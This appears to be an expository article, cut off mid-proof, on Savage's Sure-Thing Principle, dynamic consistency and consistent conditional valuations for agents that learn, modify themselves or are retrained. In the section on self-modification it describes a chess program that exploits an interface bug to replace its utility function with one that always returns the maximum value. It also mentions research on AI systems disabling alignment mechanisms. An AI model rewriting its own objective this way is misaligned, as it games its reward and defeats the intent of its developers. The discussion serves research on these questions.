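# The Sure-Thing Principle and the consistency of an AI agent's valuations across learning, self-modification and retraining

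## Background: planning, learning and changing oneself

The Sure-Thing Principle is a rule of decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Roughly, it holds that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in the cases where both give the same result. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) named the principle in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, and made it one of the postulates of his theory of rational choice. In *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals*, Berton, Doldi and Maggis (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can put a consistent value on its options after every fact it might learn if and only if its preferences obey the principle.

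The result bears on any agent whose valuations change over time. An AI system's valuations can change when it learns something, when it modifies its own program, or when its developers retrain it. In each case, one can ask whether its later valuations are consistent with its earlier ones, and whether that consistency requires the Sure-Thing Principle.

### States, events, acts and plans

In Savage's theory, a *state* is a description of the world that is complete in every relevant respect. An *event* is a set of states. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act. Loosely, an agent prefers one act to another if it would choose that act when only those two were available.

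The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The two states are rain and no rain, and the two acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. Taking it leads to a dry but encumbered walk in either state, while leaving it leads to a wet walk if it rains and a dry, unencumbered walk if it does not. Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.6 and that the walker's utilities, which measure how strongly the walker favors each outcome, are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and unencumbered. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

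Whoever describes the problem chooses how finely to divide the states. Savage gives the example of a dozen eggs, each of which may be rotten. If only the one brown egg matters, there are two states. If all twelve matter, there are 2¹² states, and "the brown egg is rotten" is an event that contains 2¹¹ of them. Similarly, "rain" is a single state for the walker above, but it would be an event containing more than one state if the difference between drizzle and a downpour mattered.

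Savage treated a plan as an act, not as a separate concept. If a cook might break a rotten egg into the omelet, one available act is "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A whole chain of later decisions thus becomes one decision taken now. He conceded that nobody can plan everything this way, since even a picnic or a game of chess is too complex to plan in full. In practice, people apply the method to small, artificially simple worlds. Within such a world, one can write any plan as a *spliced act*. The spliced act $f_A h$ gives the outcomes of $f$ in the states of event $A$ and the outcomes of $h$ in all other states. If the walker can look out of the window before leaving the house, splicing gives four plans.

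| Plan | Utility if it rains (0.6) | Utility if it stays dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella whatever the weather | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Leave it whatever the weather | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Take it if it rains, leave it otherwise | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Leave it if it rains, take it otherwise | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Now the walker looks out and sees rain. In this framework, learning an event means discarding every state outside it. Only the rain column is left, where taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 2. These numbers are *conditional valuations*, the values an agent puts on its acts after learning that an event occurred.

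Before looking, the walker preferred leaving the umbrella to taking it, by 4.4 to 4. After seeing rain, the walker prefers taking it, though nothing in the walker's plans has changed. The first preference compared the two acts across both states, and leaving came out ahead because of the value of walking without an umbrella in dry weather. But the walker already favored taking the umbrella *in case of rain*, so taking it on seeing rain carries out the better plan. With the dry-weather part of the plan fixed at "leave", switching the rain part from "leave" to "take" raises the value from 4.4 to 5.6. With the dry-weather part fixed at "take", the same switch raises the value from 2.8 to 4.

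Savage dealt with a similar puzzle. A person going on a picnic has money for either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers to buy the suit, but prefers the racket after hearing that the picnic will not be near water. Savage answered that the outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless new racket while the friends swim, rather than just owning the suit or the racket. He assumed that no news reverses anyone's ranking of outcomes described this fully. This postulate is separate from the Sure-Thing Principle, and theories that let utility depend on the state do not assume it.

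### Learning, self-modification and retraining

The umbrella case is the simplest kind of change. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish preference changes caused by new beliefs from those caused by new values. They describe the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of the first kind. In this model, when an agent comes to accept that $A$ is true, the preferences it already had conditional on $A$ become its actual preferences, but its evaluation of each complete possible world does not change.

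Savage defined preference "given $B$" without reference to time. A person prefers one act to another given $B$ if the person prefers it once the two acts have been altered to agree outside $B$. Under that definition, the preferences given rain always match the plan for rain, because they are part of it. But a real agent's later preferences come from some process, such as a rule for revising probabilities, and that process may not reproduce the plan. The later preferences therefore need their own symbol. Below, $\succ$ stands for preference at the time of planning and $\succ_A$ for preference after the agent has learned $A$, with $\sim$ and $\sim_A$ for indifference.

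Some of what people call learning doesn't fit this picture. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) distinguishes learning that an event has occurred from realizing how contingencies are related. Working out another digit of π is the second kind because, as Savage remarked, logic alone determines the digit and only the effort of computing it was missing.

In *self-modification*, by contrast, the agent chooses how it will make later decisions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this formally. Each action in the model specifies both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will run at the next step. A policy is a rule that maps the whole history so far to the next action. An agent that leaves itself unchanged picks its current policy again. In a variant of the model, the agent picks its next utility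 function, which determines its later behavior. The paper's example is a chess program that is supposed to maximize its reward for winning. The program finds a bug in the text interface through which it submits moves, and uses it to replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum value whatever happens on the board.

By this standard, ordinary machine learning during operation is not self-modification. Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps revising its estimates of how good each move is, will respond differently to the same position after a thousand games. But a single fixed rule determines its next move from its full history, so Everitt and colleagues count it as following one policy throughout. The same is true of the walker with the umbrella. The chess program that rewrites its utility function does modify itself, which makes the question of fit more pressing. It chooses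 the change using its current utility function, which values winning, but then evaluates the result using the new one, which any position satisfies.

In *retraining*, developers rather than the agent choose the change. They supply new examples or new rewards, and a training procedure adjusts the system's parameters, leaving it with somewhat different valuations. Everitt and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that agents can change themselves but that nobody else, such as the agent's creator, can change them back. There is no general reason to expect the valuations after retraining to fit the earlier ones. Often the developers intend them not to fit, because the earlier valuations were faulty. A narrow correction can also affect other valuations. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give the example of someone who ranks three brands of mustard in the order A, B, C and then comes to like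 C better than A. The new order might be C, A, B or C, B, A, and the correction alone does not determine which.

The line between learning and retraining also depends on how one models the agent. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) offers two descriptions of agents that update their values as information comes in. One can treat such an agent as uncertain about which values are right, with a probability for each candidate, or as a series of agents, each of which determines its successor's values. On the first description, a correction from the developers is more evidence, and the agent could have planned for it as the walker planned for rain. On the second, the correction creates a new agent. A practical test is whether the agent's earlier valuations covered the case. If its plan had a branch for "the developers tell me that I was wrong about this", then hearing it is learning.

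### What it means for valuations to fit

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still prefers, after learning, the continuation that it preferred when it planned for that case. For all acts $f$, $g$ and $h$ and every event $A$ that it might learn:

$$f_A h \succ g_A h \;\Rightarrow\; f_A h \succ_A g_A h$$

The two plans differ only inside $A$, so the agent's preference between them depends only on what it wants to do if $A$ occurs. The walker passes this test, preferring "take it if it rains, leave it otherwise" to "leave it whatever the weather" both before and after looking out of the window.

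*Branch-independence* is a condition on the later preferences alone. After learning $A$, the agent ignores what would have happened outside $A$:

$$f_A h \sim_A f_A k \quad \text{for all } f, h, k$$

Once it is raining, it should make no difference to the walker whether a dry day would have been worth 8 or 80. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) puts the idea in terms of data. A statistician who expects to compare her actions after seeing a particular result has no reason to let her plans for other results affect the comparison. Economists call this condition consequentialism, which is easily confused with the moral theory of the same name. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* explains that in decision theory the word means judging an act solely by its possible consequences.

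A *preference reversal* is a failure of dynamic consistency in which the later preference is strictly opposed to the earlier one:

$$f_A h \succ g_A h \quad \text{but} \quad g_A h \succ_A f_A h$$

The walker would show a reversal by planning to take the umbrella if it rains, seeing rain, and then wanting to leave it behind, despite disliking getting wet as much as before and having learned nothing else. But a walker who looks out and sees a light drizzle has learned "drizzle", a more specific event than "rain", and should be held to the plan for drizzle. *Conservative Updating* (2021) proposes a weaker condition that tolerates such reversals when the agent cannot be completely sure that it is making the right decision.

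Preferences can also reverse without anyone learning anything about the world. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If that impatience persists, then on day 50 the person will prefer one apple immediately to two the next day. The passage of time produces this reversal, and the Sure-Thing Principle, which concerns uncertainty about states, does not apply to it.

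The apple case does bring out *reflective consistency*. Someone who foresees the lapse on day 50 has a reason to place a binding order for two apples now, and so to take the decision out of the later self's hands. An agent is reflectively consistent if, given the chance to change how it will later decide, it does not want to. Write $D_0$ for its present way of deciding and $V(D)$ for the value that it now places on deciding by rule $D$ from here on. Then:

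$$V(D_0) \ge V(D) \quad \text{for every rule } D \text{ that it could adopt}$$

A stricter notion, reflective stability, requires that the agent find the alternatives unacceptable. The standard example, used in Arbital's *Reflective stability*, is a machine that values only paperclips and will build only other machines that do the same. Neither notion implies that the values are good. AI safety researchers care about stability because they want to design alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it had the option. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues describe this problem in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024). They wrote that such problems were not obviously present in the language models of the time, and they proposed a way that later models might develop them.

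### The question in its exact form

Must an agent's preferences obey the Sure-Thing Principle for its conditional valuations to stay consistent, and consistent in which sense?

The literature uses the word "consistent" for several things. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) defines dynamic consistency by a two-way condition, under which the agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ after learning $A$ if and only if, beforehand, it weakly preferred $f_A g$ to $g$. This condition is stronger than the definition above. If $f$ and $g$ agree on $A$, then $f_A g$ is the same act as $g$, so the agent must be indifferent between $f$ and $g$ after learning $A$. An argument that starts from the two-way condition therefore already assumes branch-independence.

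*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) reports a weaker definition, by the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, that constrains only the plan the agent originally liked best. After the agent learns $A$, that plan must still be at least as good as any available plan that agrees with it outside $A$. If the walker also owned a raincoat and ranked raincoat, umbrella and taking nothing in that order for rain, this definition would require the raincoat to stay on top but would let the umbrella and taking nothing swap places.

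Suppose the holder of a lottery ticket will learn tomorrow whether it has reached the final draw, and that in each case there is a price at which the holder would be just willing to sell it. Berton and colleagues call these valuations consistent if the holder is indifferent today between the ticket and a promise of the price for whichever case occurs. Their theorem requires this consistency at every event. An agent that can learn only certain facts might need it at far fewer events, so *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* imposes a weaker Sure-Thing Principle that covers only the data a statistician could observe.

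## What the Sure-Thing Principle demands

Savage introduced the principle in 1954 with a story about a businessman deciding whether to buy a property, who considers the next presidential election relevant to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democratic candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was. So he concludes that he should buy, even though he does not know who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision found such ready acceptance.

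The reasoning assumes that buying the property does not affect who wins. Without a similar assumption, a student could argue that studying is pointless, because it is unnecessary if she will pass and wasted if she will fail. This argument fails because studying changes her chance of passing. In Savage's theory, acts do not affect which state is true, so the problem does not arise.

### From two acts to four

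The businessman compares only two acts, buying and not buying, and finds that buying is better in each case. This is *dominance* reasoning. Savage's formal postulate, P2, looks quite different. Write $f \succeq g$ when the agent considers $f$ at least as good as $g$. Then for all acts $f$, $g$, $h$ and $k$ and every event $A$:

$$f_A h \succeq g_A h \iff f_A k \succeq g_A k$$

P2 relates two pairs of spliced acts. In the pair on the left, the agent chooses between $f$ and $g$ for the states in $A$, with $h$ fixed for all other states. In the pair on the right, $k$ replaces $h$. The two acts in each pair give identical outcomes outside $A$, so P2 requires that those outcomes not affect the ranking.

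*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) points out this mismatch between the story and the postulate, and offers a horse race as a better illustration. Suppose a bettor prefers a bet that pays $100 if horse 1 wins to one that pays $100 if horse 2 wins. Now let both bets also pay $100 if horse 3 wins. Under P2, the bettor must keep the same preference, because horse 3 adds the same payoff to both bets.

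Savage's definition of "preferred given $A$" depends on P2. There are many ways to alter two acts so that they agree outside $A$, and if the agent's preference depended on which one we used, it would have no single preference given $A$. Denti and Pomatto (2024) note in *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle* that P2 makes the choice of $h$ irrelevant, so the conditional preference is well defined. In the list of postulates at the front of his book, Savage stated P2 as the requirement that an agent can compare any two acts given any event. Unlike $\succ_A$, this conditional preference belongs to the time of planning.

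### An agent that violates P2

Consider an agent that values an act at half its average outcome plus half its worst outcome, treating all states as equally likely:

$$V(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{worst}(f)$$

We will call it the *cautious agent*. Suppose there are three states and $A$ consists of states 1 and 2. Act $f$ yields 9 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while $g$ yields 4 in both.

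| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average | Worst | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ on $A$, 0 elsewhere | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 1.50 |
| $g$ on $A$, 0 elsewhere | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 1.33 |
| $f$ on $A$, 10 elsewhere | 9 | 0 | 10 | 6.33 | 0 | 3.17 |
| $g$ on $A$, 10 elsewhere | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6.00 | 4 | 5.00 |

The agent prefers $f$ when state 3 pays 0 and $g$ when it pays 10. The average payment is a third of a point higher under $f$ whatever state 3 pays, but the effect of the choice on the worst outcome depends on state 3. When state 3 pays 0, the worst outcome is 0 under either act, so the agent prefers $f$ for its higher average. When state 3 pays 10, $g$ raises the worst outcome from 0 to 4, which far outweighs its lower average. The preference switches when the payment in state 3 passes one third. The agent therefore has no well-defined preference between $f$ and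 $g$ given $A$.

The cautious agent behaves sensibly in other respects. If one of an act's outcomes improves, the average rises and the worst outcome gets no worse, so the agent always values the improved act more highly.

### Dominance and state-independence

Savage also used the businessman's reasoning to motivate P3, the postulate from the picnic example that no news reverses the ranking of outcomes. For outcomes $x$ and $y$, any act $h$ and any event $A$ that is not null:

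$$x \succeq y \iff x_A h \succeq y_A h$$

An event is *null* if the agent is indifferent between all acts that differ only on that event. Under P3, an agent that prefers $x$ to $y$ overall must also prefer getting $x$ to getting $y$ on any event that is not null. Pawitan and Lee mention health as a possible exception, since how much use someone can make of money depends on their health.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, work out how the two postulates relate to the story. They prove that each is equivalent to a form of dominance, provided that preferences are complete and transitive. The two forms differ in what it means for the businessman to "know" that an event occurs. Divide the states into events $E_1, \dots, E_n$:

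- P2 is equivalent to the condition that if $f_{E_i} h \succeq g_{E_i} h$ for every $i$, then $f \succeq g$. Knowing that $E_i$ occurs means comparing acts that agree everywhere else, and some uncertainty may remain within $E_i$.
- P3 is equivalent to a condition on acts that give a single outcome on each $E_i$. If $f$'s outcome is at least as good as $g$'s on every $E_i$, then $f \succeq g$, and if it is strictly better on some $E_i$ that is not null, then $f \succ g$. Here, knowing that $E_i$ occurs settles exactly what each act will yield.

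The proof for P2 shows why a story about two acts leads to a postulate about four. It begins with the plan to buy whoever wins. Changing this to "do not buy if the Democrat wins, otherwise buy" makes the plan worse, because the businessman prefers buying given a Democratic win. Changing the Republican case to "do not buy" as well makes it worse again, because he also prefers buying given a Republican win. The result is the plan never to buy, so by transitivity he prefers buying to not buying. But the plan says "buy" in the other case during the first change and "do not buy" during the second. The argument therefore needs his preference in each case not to depend on what the plan does in the other, which P2 guarantees.

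The cautious agent violates this form of dominance. It prefers $f$ to $g$ on states 1 and 2 when both acts yield 0 everywhere else. When both instead yield 10 in state 3, neither is better there, yet the agent prefers $g$ to $f$.

Baccelli and Hartmann also combine the two postulates, P2 and P3, into one dominance condition, which they offer as a formal statement of the whole principle. Suppose an Independent is running too, and the election of any candidate would settle exactly what buying and not buying lead to. The businessman would rather own the property if the Republican wins, because of the Republican's tax policy. He would also rather own it if the Independent wins, but would rather not own it if the Democrat wins. He prefers buying when he considers the Democratic and Independent cases together, with the Republican case fixed as some other venture whether or not he buys. It seems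 that he should buy, but neither P2 nor P3 supports that conclusion alone.

P2 and P3 both imply that an agent's choice between two fixed outcomes on $A$ cannot depend on what happens outside $A$. P3 also requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way across events. P2 also requires that if $f$ is better on one part of $A$ and $g$ is better on another, the way the agent settles this conflict must not depend on what happens outside $A$.

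The cautious agent satisfies P3, and so the common core, but violates P2 because act $f$ is better in state 1, $g$ is better in state 2, and the payment in state 3 determines which act it prefers. Such a conflict requires at least two states, so the agent never violates P2 when $A$ is a single state. Denti and Pomatto count an event as satisfying the principle only if P2 holds for both the event and its complement. State 3 does not qualify, because P2 fails for its complement, states 1 and 2 together.

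Whether P2 faithfully captures the businessman's reasoning is still disputed. Liu (2017) argues in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* that P2 is strictly stronger than what Savage originally intended. Baccelli and Hartmann's equivalence does not refute this, because their condition already interprets "if he knew" as a comparison of spliced acts, whatever background they share. An agent can satisfy weaker interpretations, such as decomposability, while violating P2.

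The words "if he knew" cause other problems too. Aumann, Hart and Perry (2005), in *Conditioning and the Sure-Thing Principle*, resolved a conceptual puzzle related to the principle by closely examining conditional probability and its use. A related difficulty arises in standard models of knowledge, which divide the states into cells and let the agent know only which cell contains the true state. According to *Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results*, Moses and Nachum showed in 1990 that such models cannot express the principle meaningfully. The businessman does not know who will win, so he does not know in any state he considers possible, and none of those states shows what he would do if he knew. Savage saw a version of this problem and kept the informal principle out of his postulates because it would have introduced undefined terms about knowledge and possibility. P2 avoids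 such terms by referring only to the agent's present preferences between acts.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais put forward the most famous case against P2 in the early 1950s. In one version, one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. The prizes are in thousands of dollars.

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 500 | 500 | 500 |
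| II | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| III | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| IV | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Many people prefer I to II, because I makes them rich for certain. They also prefer IV to III, because IV offers a prize five times as large for a slightly lower chance of winning. Let $A$ be tickets 1 to 11. On $A$, I pays the same as III, and II pays the same as IV. Outside $A$, in the last column, I and II both pay 500, while III and IV both pay 0. The two choices differ only in this shared payoff, so P2 requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV.

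Changing the utility of money does not help. If $u$ is the utility function, an expected utility maximizer prefers I to II only if

$$0.11\,u(500) > 0.10\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and prefers IV to III only if the opposite inequality holds. The cautious agent, by contrast, makes exactly the Allais choices. If it treats each ticket as a state and measures outcomes in thousands of dollars, it values I at 500 and II at 347.5, but III at 27.5 and IV at 125.

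Allais did not regard these choices as mistakes. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais was arguing about how a rational person chooses, although later economists mostly treated the paradox as evidence about how people actually behave. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) identify two defenses of the choices in Allais's work. One is that a prudent person may give special weight to certainty when the guaranteed prize is large. The other, which they consider deeper, is that chances can complement each other. The 1 percent chance of getting nothing on ticket 1 is the only such chance in bet II. In bet IV it comes on top of an 89 percent chance of getting nothing, and Allais thought it could reasonably weigh less there. P2 rules this out because it requires the agent to compare the outcomes on tickets 1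 to 11 without regard to the other tickets.

Savage first chose I over II and IV over III. After seeing that this violated his principle, he switched from IV to III and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Pawitan and Lee object that the principle did not determine which preference he should correct. He could equally well have kept IV and switched from I to II.

They also offer an argument for the principle. Suppose that someone makes both choices at once and that a single draw settles all the bets. Holding I and IV together pays the same on every ticket as holding II and III together, so preferring one package to the other would be irrational. Yet someone who makes the Allais choices seems to prefer I and IV. The argument works only if preferring each part of a package means preferring the whole, and Allais's point about complementary chances gives a reason to deny that. Someone who prefers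 I for its certainty can still be indifferent between the two packages.

The tickets were added later. Allais was criticizing the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which agents choose between probabilities of outcomes and there are no states. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the ticket version challenges P2 instead of that theory's independence axiom. The two conditions are closely related, but independence is more demanding.

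### The Ellsberg urn

The agent knows every probability in the Allais case, but not in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example. An urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent draws one ball, and each bet pays 100 dollars or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
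| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People tend to prefer betting on red to betting on black, but they also tend to prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Here $A$ is the event that the ball is red or black. The second pair of bets differs from the first only if the ball is yellow, in which case both bets pay 100 instead of 0, yet the preference reverses.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people prefer to know their chances. The chance of red is exactly one third and that of "black or yellow" exactly two thirds, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because betting on red rather than black suggests that red is more likely, while betting on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" suggests that black is. The cautious agent, by contrast, treats the three colors as equally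 likely, and the worst outcome of every bet is 0, so it is indifferent within each pair. P2 can therefore fail either because of an agent's attitude to known risks or because the agent has no definite probabilities. Ellsberg reported that Savage, too, found himself wanting to violate the principle in cases like these.

### Writing regret into the outcomes

One way to defend P2 is to accept the Allais choices as rational but deny that they violate it. Someone who takes bet II and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain 500,000 dollars, and will probably regret it. Ticket 1 also pays nothing under bet IV, but bet III would probably have paid nothing too, so there is less cause for regret. If the outcomes are really "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret", then bets II and IV differ on ticket 1, and P2 no longer links the two choices. The cautious agent could use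 the same defense by distinguishing a 0 that is an act's only bad outcome from a 0 that is one of several. According to Mongin and Baccelli's *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Richard Bradley largely endorses this kind of strategy in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017).

If the strategy lets any difference in context make two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choice violates P2, and the principle forbids nothing. Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who complained that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without some constraint the theory becomes empty, both as a description of behavior and as a guide to it.

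Philosophers have proposed constraints on when to treat two outcomes as different. John Broome would distinguish them only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and James Dreier only if the agent actually prefers one. Baccelli and Mongin find Dreier's rule more defensible but hard to apply. A person can say that she avoided bet II for fear of regret, but this does not establish that she distinguishes the outcomes as the defense requires.

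One way to test an appeal to regret is to spell it out as a theory and check whether that theory yields both the Allais choices and P2. In such theories, regret usually depends on the difference between what a bet pays on a ticket and what the other bet would have paid on the same ticket. On tickets 12 to 100 the two bets in each pair pay the same, so there is nothing to regret. On tickets 1 to 11 the possible regrets are the same in both pairs. An agent that minimizes its greatest possible regret therefore obeys P2, but it will not make the Allais choices of I and IV.

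In disappointment theories, the value of an outcome depends on how it compares with what the agent could have expected from the same bet. Bet II pays 695,000 dollars on average and bet IV pays 250,000, so getting nothing is a greater disappointment with bet II. A theory of this kind can produce the Allais choices, but it violates P2 because it lets the payments on tickets 12 to 100 affect the value of drawing ticket 1.

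The strategy works better for Ellsberg's urn, where one can redescribe the states as well as the outcomes. Suppose each state specifies the mixture of colors in the urn, and the outcome of a bet in that state is a gamble with known chances. An agent that dislikes not knowing which gamble it faces can then make Ellsberg's choices while maximizing expected utility over the possible mixtures. But the principle now applies to different acts from those in the original table, where the choices still violate it.

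The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic to redescription. He would keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function instead. That would answer the charge of emptiness if the constraints were specific enough to rule out some choices. He concedes that models of regret built this way may be impractical, as Mongin and Baccelli claim.

Redescribing outcomes is reasonable when there is independent evidence that the agent cares about the added feature. A person who would pay to avoid regret in other situations cares about regret, so a description of her outcomes that left it out would be incomplete. There is no such evidence for the cautious agent. Its rule uses only a list of numbers, and calling a 0 "the only bad outcome" just restates what the act yields in other states. Such labels also fit badly with Savage's framework, in which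 an act may assign any outcome to any state. The framework would have to include an act that yields "the only bad outcome" in every state, and it is hard to see what preferring or rejecting that act could mean.

The labels also make a learning agent's valuations depend on tickets it has ruled out. Once ticket 1 has come up, the holder of bet II knows that tickets 12 to 100 did not, but the value of "nothing, with regret" still depends on what those tickets would have paid. An agent that keeps P2 by using such labels therefore gives up branch-independence for the money itself.

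## The theorem linking the principle to consistent conditional valuations

P2 concerns the agent's preferences at a single time, when it makes its plans. To connect P2 with what the agent will value later, Berton and colleagues (*SIAM Journal on Financial Mathematics*, 2025) consider, for each case the agent might learn about, the fixed amount it would accept today in place of an act. If these amounts are consistent with one another, they can serve as the agent's conditional valuations.

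### Replacing an act with prices

The idea goes back to the mathematician Oscar Chisini, who in 1929 defined a mean as a single number that can replace every number in a list without changing some quantity of interest. If $T$ is that quantity, the mean $m$ solves

$$T(x_1, \dots, x_n) = T(m, \dots, m)$$

Suppose a car covers two stretches of equal length at 40 and 60 kilometers per hour. If the quantity of interest is the total travel time, the mean speed is 48, because driving both stretches at 48 takes just as long. A different $T$ would give a different mean.

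For an agent choosing between acts, $T$ is its valuation and $m$ is the act's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the act. The cautious agent values the act (9, 0, 10), which yields 9, 0 and 10 in its three states, at 3.17. It also values a sure 3.17 at 3.17, so the act's certainty equivalent is 3.17.

The conditional version uses one number for each case. Suppose the agent will learn which of several cells contains the true state. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the collection of events that this information settles, namely the cells and every union of cells. An act $g$ is *$\mathcal{G}$-measurable* if, as here, it yields a single outcome throughout each cell. Such an act is a conditional value of $f$ given $\mathcal{G}$ if

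$$f_A 0 \sim g_A 0 \quad \text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{G}$$

The agent is indifferent today between getting $f$ on $A$ and getting $g$ on $A$, when both yield 0 elsewhere. Berton, Doldi and Maggis call $g$ the *conditional Chisini mean* of $f$. For an agent that values acts at their average, $g$ is the ordinary conditional expectation of $f$. If the three states are equally likely and such an agent will learn whether state 3 holds, its conditional value of (9, 0, 10) is (4.5, 4.5, 10).

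This condition is demanding because it must hold for every $A$. The equation for each cell determines the value of $g$ on that cell, and the equations for unions of cells hold only if those values are consistent with one another. The largest union is the set of all states, and its equation is the condition that the holder of the lottery ticket had to meet.

### The equivalence

The theorem is about agents with complete, transitive preferences that meet two further conditions. The acts are bounded, and their outcomes are real numbers.

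- *Strict monotonicity*: if $x < y$, then replacing $x$ with $y$ on an event that is not null makes an act strictly better, whatever it yields elsewhere.
- *Pointwise continuity*: if a sequence of acts within common bounds approaches $f$ state by state, the agent's valuation of those acts approaches its valuation of $f$.

For such an agent, Berton and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent:

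1. The agent's preferences satisfy P2.
2. Every act has a conditional value given any information $\mathcal{G}$.
3. Every act has a conditional value given the answer to any single question of the form "did $A$ occur?"

The third statement implies P2, even though it looks much weaker than the second because it covers only information with two cells. So if an agent violates P2, there is some yes-or-no question and some act for which the agent has no consistent pair of valuations, one for each answer.

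With finitely many states, pointwise continuity is ordinary continuity, and the cautious agent satisfies it. The agent also satisfies strict monotonicity, since it values an improved act more highly. With infinitely many states, it can fail the continuity condition. For example, a sequence of acts might lose 1 on events that shrink to nothing and yield 0 elsewhere. In each state the loss eventually disappears, so the acts approach a sure 0. But the worst outcome of every act in the sequence is still −1, so the agent values none of them above −0.5.

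Consistent valuations require P2 only for agents whose preferences are strictly monotonic, meaning that they value every improvement to an outcome. Consider an agent that values an act at its worst outcome alone. It is indifferent between (9, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0), because the worst outcome of each is 0. If the outcome in state 3 is 10 instead, it strictly prefers (4, 4, 10) to (9, 0, 10), so it violates P2. But it still has conditional values for all information, because replacing the outcomes in each cell with the worst outcome in that cell never changes the worst outcome overall. The theorem does not apply to this agent because its preferences are not strictly monotonic. Raising the 9 in (9, 0, 0) to 12, for example, makes no difference to it.

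### From P2 to prices, and back

Suppose first that the agent obeys P2 and that its information has finitely many cells. Take a cell $A$ that is not null, and set the outcome to 0 elsewhere. Then $f$ on $A$ is no better than getting its highest outcome throughout $A$, and no worse than getting its lowest. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between $f$ on $A$ and some sure amount $x_A$ between these two outcomes, and by strict monotonicity there is only one such amount. This step does not use P2, so even an agent that violates P2 has a price for each cell taken separately.

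P2 makes it possible to combine the prices. Take two cells $A$ and $B$, and list what an act yields on $A$, on $B$ and everywhere else. The agent is indifferent between $f$ and $x_A$ on $A$ when $B$ yields 0. By P2, it is still indifferent when $B$ yields $f$. It can therefore make one replacement after the other:

$$(f,\ f,\ 0) \sim (x_A,\ f,\ 0) \sim (x_A,\ x_B,\ 0)$$

Repeating the step covers any finite number of cells. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (Doldi and Maggis, 2022) calls the two-cell condition *pasting*.

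Some information has infinitely many cells, such as a measurement of unlimited precision. Each exact reading may be a null event, so the agent cannot value acts one reading at a time. For this case, the 2022 paper takes the largest $\mathcal{G}$-measurable act, ignoring null events, that the agent finds no better than $f$ on any event in $\mathcal{G}$. If this act were strictly worse than $f$ on some event in $\mathcal{G}$, raising it slightly on some non-null event would give a larger act that is still no better than $f$ on any event in $\mathcal{G}$, which is a contradiction. So the agent must be indifferent between the two on every event in $\mathcal{G}$.

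For the other direction, suppose that the agent has conditional values for every yes-or-no question. Take an event $A$ and suppose that $f_A h \succeq g_A h$. We need to show that $f_A k \succeq g_A k$ for any other act $k$.

If $A$ is null, the agent is indifferent between the two acts in either case. If everything outside $A$ is null, replacing $h$ changes nothing. Otherwise, we consider the agent's prices given whether $A$ occurred.

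1. Let $x$ be the price of $f$ on $A$, and $y$ the price of $g$ on $A$. The equation that determines each price has 0 outside $A$, so neither price depends on $h$.
2. Let $z$ be the price of $h$ outside $A$. The equation for the set of all states then gives $f_A h \sim x_A z$ and $g_A h \sim y_A z$.
3. Since $f_A h \succeq g_A h$, it follows that $x_A z \succeq y_A z$. By strict monotonicity, $x \ge y$.
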